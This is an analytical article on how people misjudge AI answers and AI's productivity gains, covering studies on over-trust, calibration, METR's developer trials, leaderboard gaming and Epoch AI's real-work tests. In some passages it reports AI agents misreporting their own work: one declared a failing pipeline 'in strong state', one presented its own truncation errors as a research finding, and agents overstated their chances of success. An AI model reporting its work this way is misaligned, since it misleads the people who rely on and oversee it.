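The experiments can't show whether people are better or worse off with an AI that is usually right. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania found that people followed ChatGPT's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*. Suppose people with AI are right 93% of the time when it is right and 9% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share *q* of questions, they match the 27.5% that people achieve alone when

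0.93*q* + 0.09(1 − *q*) = 0.275,

which gives a *q* of about 22%. An AI that did better than this would increase the number of right answers. It would have to be right on about 54% of questions to reduce the number of wrong ones, because people without AI avoid many mistakes by declining. These are rough figures, since they combine experiments with different questions, but they show that even a fairly poor AI can raise people's scores while also making them wrong more often.

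### Why wrong answers look right

The recorded answers gave participants little sign that they might be wrong. When asked about a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, the AI described S-shaped finger waves in one answer, braided buns in another and loose waves in a third. Each answer included supporting details, such as the fashions of the 1930s. At least two of the three had to be wrong, but participants saw only one and couldn't compare them.

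A confident tone is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a person gets half their answers right, and sounds sure of 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. When they sound sure, they are right 80% of the time. If a chatbot also gets half its answers right, but sounds sure of 98% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones, it is right only 51% of the time when it sounds sure. People who judge a chatbot's confident tone as they would a person's will therefore trust it too much.

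*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons why models explain wrong answers so confidently. A model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it tends to produce text that fits that answer. Developers also train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. The paper's experiments measured the effect on readers and did not test either reason.

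In those experiments, 301 people in the United States read a model's explanation of its answer and then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which chatbot users don't normally see.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. With GPT-3.5, people who thought they knew a subject well were little better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who did not.

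Readers also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. The size of this error is less certain because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the selected questions right, so even a reader who knew its usual accuracy could have overestimated its score.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the third kind. Across all three models, readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the third kind.

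Readers paid attention when a model said it was unsure. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they rarely knew a better one. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Although such warnings don't give people the knowledge they lack, they can help them decide when to check an answer or decline.

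### Showing the model's reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning before an answer, which could give readers more information for judging whether the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation of the problems but found them too hard to solve. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1.

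| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument somewhat better, but even that argument raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones.

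The most promising result was the fall from 54% to 47% when people saw arguments on both sides. Only 25 people saw each version, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that plausible reasoning persuades people. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But they rated its helpfulness after judging the answer, and may have called it helpful because they had already decided to agree. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also leaves the direction of cause unclear. It reports that people who agree with a model's conclusion are less likely to notice errors in its reasoning, which could be because agreeing makes them less careful or because missing an error leads them to agree.

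Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. Chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, can include phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which make the system seem able to think. People who also overestimate how objective or knowledgeable machines are may let the system's judgement replace their own. They may then conclude from its success at one narrow task that it is competent at others, which Lack and colleagues call the fallacy of composition.

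The paper reports no experiment of its own, and it acknowledges that chain-of-thought does not necessarily make people defer more. Some of the research it cites shows that explanations can lead people to follow bad advice. In one set of experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations increased automation bias among the public, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that displayed "thinking" changes how much empathy and understanding people see in a chatbot when they discuss personal problems with it. None of this shows that hiding the reasoning would help people reject wrong answers.

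Lack and colleagues also object that the displayed text may not describe how the model reached its answer. This matters less to someone checking the answer than to someone trying to understand the model, because a reader who can follow a proof can find a mistake in it however it was produced. Displayed reasoning is most likely to mislead people who can't check it and treat its presence as evidence that the answer is right.

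### Whether models can warn their users

If readers can't recognize a wrong answer, the model might be able to flag it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how likely their answers were to be right. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people.

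One test asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. Official life tables gave the true chance that each guess would fall within a given range. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated chance of being right averaged 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. Across the whole test, the typical gap between stated and true chances was 4 percentage points for models built for step-by-step reasoning and 15 for the others. Stated confidence has become quite accurate in some settings, but it is likely to be too high on the hardest questions, where users most need a warning.

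Models do worse when they have to predict whether they can complete a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

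The researchers then offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. They chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them, and told it the result of each job it accepted. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, began to turn down more jobs and made more money. All of them still overestimated their chances. Their decisions were reasonable given those estimates, so better estimates would have led to better decisions.

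Barkan and colleagues had to switch off step-by-step reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. They allowed reasoning in a third experiment, where models worked on about 500 longer software tasks and updated their predictions along the way. The reasoning models were no better at predicting success than the others, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

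A model can also review finished work, but this helps less than one might expect. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks, then asked each to judge its own solutions. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance that its solutions worked, but only 35% did work. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

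Asking several models for a second opinion would not have solved the problem. When the three models predicted the results before any work began, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it was no better at identifying the bad ones. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad solutions, though with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

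Progress reports can be just as misleading. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent doing AI research that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its system scored about 17 points and the standard method scored 3,395. The agent had not compared the two scores before writing this.

Results from October 2026 suggest that simpler signals can sometimes be more useful than an agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested two small agents on simulated household tasks. Stated confidence separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUC of about 0.65. The number of steps taken so far did better, with an AUC of 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. The comparison may not hold for leading models, which are much stronger than these agents.

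An organisation that records how often an agent succeeds can correct the agent's overconfidence without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues used known results to adjust GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and cut the typical gap between stated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1. But the original estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating good solutions from bad ones. The adjusted estimates would therefore give most solutions around a 35% chance of working, and someone would still have to test each one.

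## Developers who felt faster than they were

Checking and correcting an AI's code takes time, and people may not notice how much. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial to find out whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. The programmers expected AI to speed them up and afterwards believed it had, but their work took longer when they could use it.

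### The trial of early 2025

The trial involved 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

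Developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred generative AI for that task. They allowed it on 136 tasks and barred it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
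|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The experts knew how the trial worked and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Earlier experiments may have misled them. Two had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as building a very basic web server.

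The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been tiny. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even if AI had added only 2% to their time, their estimate of a 20% saving would have been off by 22 percentage points.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before doing it by hand.

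These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects so well. AI seemed to slow them more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, and several found it useful for unfamiliar tasks. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to most programmers or to small new projects. They also expected that better models could speed up even these developers.

### Why experience did not correct the belief

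A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI never sees how long the same bug would have taken without it, so any estimate of the time saved depends on a guess.

The developers misjudged how AI had changed the time their work took, but they were good at judging time in other ways. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They could also report accurately how long each task took, and the measured slowdown is based on the times they recorded.

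The developers could have compared their average times with and without AI, but each did only about 15 tasks. The trial's confidence interval implies that, even after adjusting for expected difficulty, task times typically varied by a factor of about 1.8. If AI made tasks take 19% longer, a developer who did eight tasks with it and seven without would find the AI tasks faster about 29% of the time. This rough estimate treats the tasks as independent, but it shows that even a developer with perfect records could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

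Since developers were free to ignore the AI, it could slow them down only if they used it when they would have been faster alone. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism was one reason developers did this. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, so they may have been willing to give up some speed. Several said being in a study had led them to use AI too much, though a comparison between these developers and the others was inconclusive.

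More practice with Cursor did not clearly help either, at least over the first 30 to 50 hours. Developers can learn to write better prompts with practice, but they still don't see how long the same work would have taken without the tool.

### The same mistake on everyday tasks

People also overestimate how much time a chatbot saves on tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and writing a thank-you message. The chatbot was GPT-4o, in a window on the same page as the task.

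In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, while about 1,000 did them, either alone or with the chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants accurately predicted their own speed but misjudged how much AI would help. Writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take with AI, so a faster model would not have closed the gap between expected and actual time. On the easier half of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

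People did not make this mistake about every kind of help. When others predicted how long the tasks would take with help from a highly intelligent person, they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds is a less reliable guide to everyday use. The researchers made everyone in the AI group send the chatbot at least one prompt, even on tasks where they might otherwise have ignored it. They also left out wrong and careless answers, so the times don't reflect any improvement in accuracy from using AI.

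A plausible explanation for the mistake is that people confuse ease with speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related study of 1,237 people, found that tasks felt easier with AI but took just as long. Yu and colleagues found the same in their main comparison, where AI reduced reported effort from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. But in another of their studies, where people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort. Neither paper tests the explanation directly.

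Using AI also made people more likely to use it again. In the third study, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

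This could be a feedback loop in which people who use AI stop seeing how fast they are without it. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have just carried on with what they had been doing. The researchers asked which method was faster only at the end, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The study also lasted a single session, too short to show whether the habit persists.

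### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, using newer tools. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results as a measure of how AI affects developers' productivity.

METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

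METR reports these results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Readers can easily mistake them for slowdowns. The returning developers' estimate changed by 37 percentage points between the two trials, from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as "essentially unchanged", which would be true if they had been 18% slower. A rough calculation that treats the two trials as independent puts the change at more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

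METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

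Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take equally long by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and saves 5% on the other seven, for an overall saving of 18.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but researchers can't use it to measure AI's effect on tasks the developer never submitted.

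METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some did not finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR's argument depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, but the first trial showed that they could be badly wrong about its overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that their expectations had some predictive value. The speedup from AI was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted saving at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest.

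TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the best cases observed. This raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%. TFD chose values that favoured a large speedup and gave no margins of error, so the 20% figure only illustrates how large a speedup selection could plausibly have hidden. The true speedup could be higher, because the missing tasks could have gained more than any in the trial.

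### What people reported in 2026

Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI, but respondents again have to imagine how they would have done without it. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Across three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

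Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than the 38% at the most favourable end of the returning developers' interval. Newer tools and the selection effects could account for some of this gap. The survey also had selection effects, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

Even when people judge time perfectly, AI can increase their speed more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken eight by hand. The researcher was eight times as fast, but might not have made the chart if it had taken a day. If the chart is worth only as much as an hour of ordinary work, AI has added nothing to the value of that hour. METR therefore expects reported speedups to be larger than the gains in value.

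Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was under way. The trial does not prove them wrong, because its developers were different people doing different work. But a survey at the time would probably have reported a gain among developers like those in the trial, who were also sure that AI was helping them.

METR found some direct signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Their work may also have been harder to speed up.

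In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. A manager who adds up employees' estimates of the time they save faces the same difficulty.

### Measuring output instead

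Measuring output avoids asking people to imagine their work without AI, but more output doesn't always mean more useful work. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much more research those contributors were getting done. In the simplest version of the calculation, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

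Kwa's estimate falls if AI writes longer code to do the same job. Rough data from the first trial suggests that AI used 1.83 times as many lines. Adjusting for this, and for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, lowers the estimate to about 2. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which is doubtful because developers in a trial kept using a tool that slowed them down. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic's staff had reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026.

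Developers may also be right that they write code faster while their company gains little. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared software firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. Coding agents increased lines of code written by 30% and changes submitted for review by 23%. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

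Much of the extra code got held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. An engineer who saves an hour with an agent may not notice that a colleague has spent part of that hour checking the result. The estimates depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way, which the researchers can't fully test.

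### What later measurements add

METR's most recent experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Researchers gave every participant the same job, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

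Everyone did the same task, so participants could not keep their best tasks out of the experiment. But this was a pilot with only one task. It also compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how either affects people's speed compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, some of Fable 5's advantage would only make up for that.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure describes the pace of the whole company and doesn't measure how long developers take to complete their tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the figure.

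The slowdown of early 2025 therefore doesn't describe current tools well. The same developers probably became faster with AI within a year, and models have improved a great deal since. The first trial still shows that skilled people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time. Nobody has compared perceived and measured savings in this way with the tools of late 2026, so today's self-reports could be too high by much more or much less than 40 percentage points. These reports are better evidence that people like working with AI than of how much time it saves.

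A developer who wants a better estimate can copy METR's method by writing down each task, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recording how long it takes. If task times vary as much as they did in the first trial, about 25 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting that AI halves the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20% saving would take about 240 tasks, nearly as many as the trial's 16 developers completed in total.

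## Model rankings and performance on real work

A developer working alone would need months to time 240 tasks, but a website can collect far more judgements from its visitors. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, has ranked language models this way since 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on about two million of these contests. With so many votes, sampling error is small, but the ranking can still mislead if companies choose which results to publish or if voters reward something other than good answers.

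### How votes become a ranking

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a score and finds the scores that best fit the recorded votes. If models A and B have scores *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ, the chance that A's answer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*s*ᴮ − *s*ᴬ)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, while one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Users can therefore find it almost impossible to distinguish two models ranked several places apart.

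The votes measure which answer people prefer, usually after a short exchange. Because voters bring their own questions, the Arena covers open-ended requests that multiple-choice tests miss. But voters don't have to know the right answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

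Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced that "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (quoted in a reader comment on the blog thezvi). The score ranked second, but Tech Edition (2025) reported that developers could not get the version that earned it. Meta's website described that version as optimised for "conversationality".

LMArena then added the downloadable version of Maverick. It ranked 32nd, according to an 11 April post included in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

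In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to suit human preferences, and promised to update its own policies. LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

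The voters may have judged the experimental model quite accurately, but readers of the ranking mistakenly applied that judgement to another model with nearly the same name. The released model's 32nd place measures how much people liked its answers, and is only weak evidence of, for example, whether its code worked.

### Length, formatting and style control

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In them, the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The two versions of Maverick may have differed in other ways, so the fall from second to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

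LMArena had already introduced a correction for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). The correction extends the Bradley–Terry model to include differences in length and formatting between the two answers. It then estimates the models' scores and each difference's effect on votes at the same time.

Suppose that when two models are equally good, an answer twice as long as the other wins 56% of the time. On the Arena's scale, that win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.56/0.44), or about 42 points. A model that always wrote twice as much as its opponents would gain those 42 points without being any better, and style control would remove them.

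The correction works only for features that LMArena measures, so flattery could still raise a model's score if the correction covers only length and formatting. It can also correct too much, because some long answers win by including something useful that the short ones leave out, and the votes alone can't fully separate that from a preference for length.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues found that some companies could also improve their scores because LMArena let them test several unreleased models at once and publish only the result they liked. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main Arena, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

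This practice raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score contains some sampling error, and the company picks the one whose error happens to be most favourable. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* variants will on average look better than it is by

*n* × ∫ *z* *φ*(*z*) *Φ*(*z*)^(*n*−1) d*z*

standard errors, where *φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution and *Φ*(*z*) is the chance of a value below *z*. For 27 variants, this comes to 2.0.

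The size of a standard error depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena twice under different names. It scored 1052 once and 1069 the other time, with margins of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard error is about 11 points, which gives the following figures:

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score | In points | Chance that at least one variant's 95% interval lies wholly above its true score |
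|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 72% |

As the last column shows, a published margin of error is correct for a model chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because its score was high.

A bonus of 22 points would raise a model's win rate against an equally strong model from 50% to only about 53%. It can still change the ranking because scores are close together. Two copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart, a gap that chance alone would produce more than a quarter of the time, and four other models ranked between them.

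Real variants also differ in quality, so testing many of them helps a company find a better model as well as one that scores higher by luck. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 100 points from just ten variants, so neither number is a firm estimate.

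LMArena disputed the paper. It told TechCrunch that the test isn't unfair to a company just because another submits more models. In a post on X, it compared the simulation to complaining about the basketball player Stephen Curry's three-point record on the grounds that he comes from the same population as other players. Its point was that the top performer in a group may really be the best.

Part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring variant can be real. Suppose the variants' true scores vary by as much as the sampling error, with a standard deviation of 11 points for each. The best of 27 will look about 31 points better than the average variant, and about half of that advantage will be real. The other half will disappear if LMArena scores the model on new votes after its release. Users get the real half only if the company releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

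Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they can't show how much Meta gained from testing so many. Luck in choosing a variant probably can't explain a fall of 30 places, and tuning the model for conversation seems likelier to have been the main cause. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say their interest in the subject began when the Arena seemed to show one of their models less often than its rivals.

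Private testing also lets companies collect the prompts that voters send to their models. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those in the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve performance on the other tasks they examined. A model trained on the kind of questions voters ask can therefore climb the ranking without becoming much more useful for other tasks.

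### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Even a ranking that nobody has gamed may be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same.

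The two models differed much more when Epoch tested them on some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

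Epoch had designed the test for an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each of the six models got roughly the information a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. The models worked without human help and had one attempt at each task, so the test doesn't measure how consistent a model is over repeated tries.

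Epoch grades the work by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements for good work. The score is the share of requirements met, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65%, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

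A single mistake can spoil work that is mostly competent. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

A model can therefore score high on a rubric and still produce very few usable results. If a task has 20 items and a model has an independent 65% chance of satisfying each one, it will almost never satisfy all 20. At 82% per item, it will satisfy all of them about 2% of the time, and at 95%, about 36% of the time. Real items aren't independent, and a draft that satisfies most of them may still save an employee time. But a manager who reads 82% as "right four times out of five" will greatly overestimate how much of the work can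 go out unchecked.

### How far eleven tasks can take us

Epoch's tasks are realistic, but there are only 11 of them. By the formula for a record without exceptions, a model that fails all 11 could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on work of the same kind. Testing six models doesn't make the results much more reliable, because they all attempt the same tasks. If Epoch happened to pick unusually hard ones, every model would look worse than it is.

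The 17-point gap between the two leaders is uncertain for the same reason. If the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across the 11 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about zero to 34 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would run from about 7 to 27. Fable 5.2 is probably better at Epoch's kind of work, but the size of its lead could easily change with another set of tasks.

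Epoch's choice of tasks also makes total failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes sense for tracking what they can't yet do, but it means the test can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

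A larger test of professional work ranks the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues considered it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because the tests cover different work. If the 206 tasks were divided evenly, each field had only about 19, so the conclusions about any one field are based on a sample not much larger than Epoch's.

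Overall scores hide differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an earlier version of Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that bought the overall leader would have got the weaker model for its own work, at least by this measure.

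Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them and repeating the test as models improve. This method may be more useful to other organisations than Epoch's results. An employer that uses it still has a small sample, but the sample comes from work its staff regularly do.

### Counting the failures

Readers of an AI company's announcement may see only the successes. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the price of each solution and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten succeeded and every attempt cost $2,000, each solution would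 have cost $20,000 once the failures were included.

The ten solutions are strong evidence of capability, however many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier mathematical results by AI an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research.

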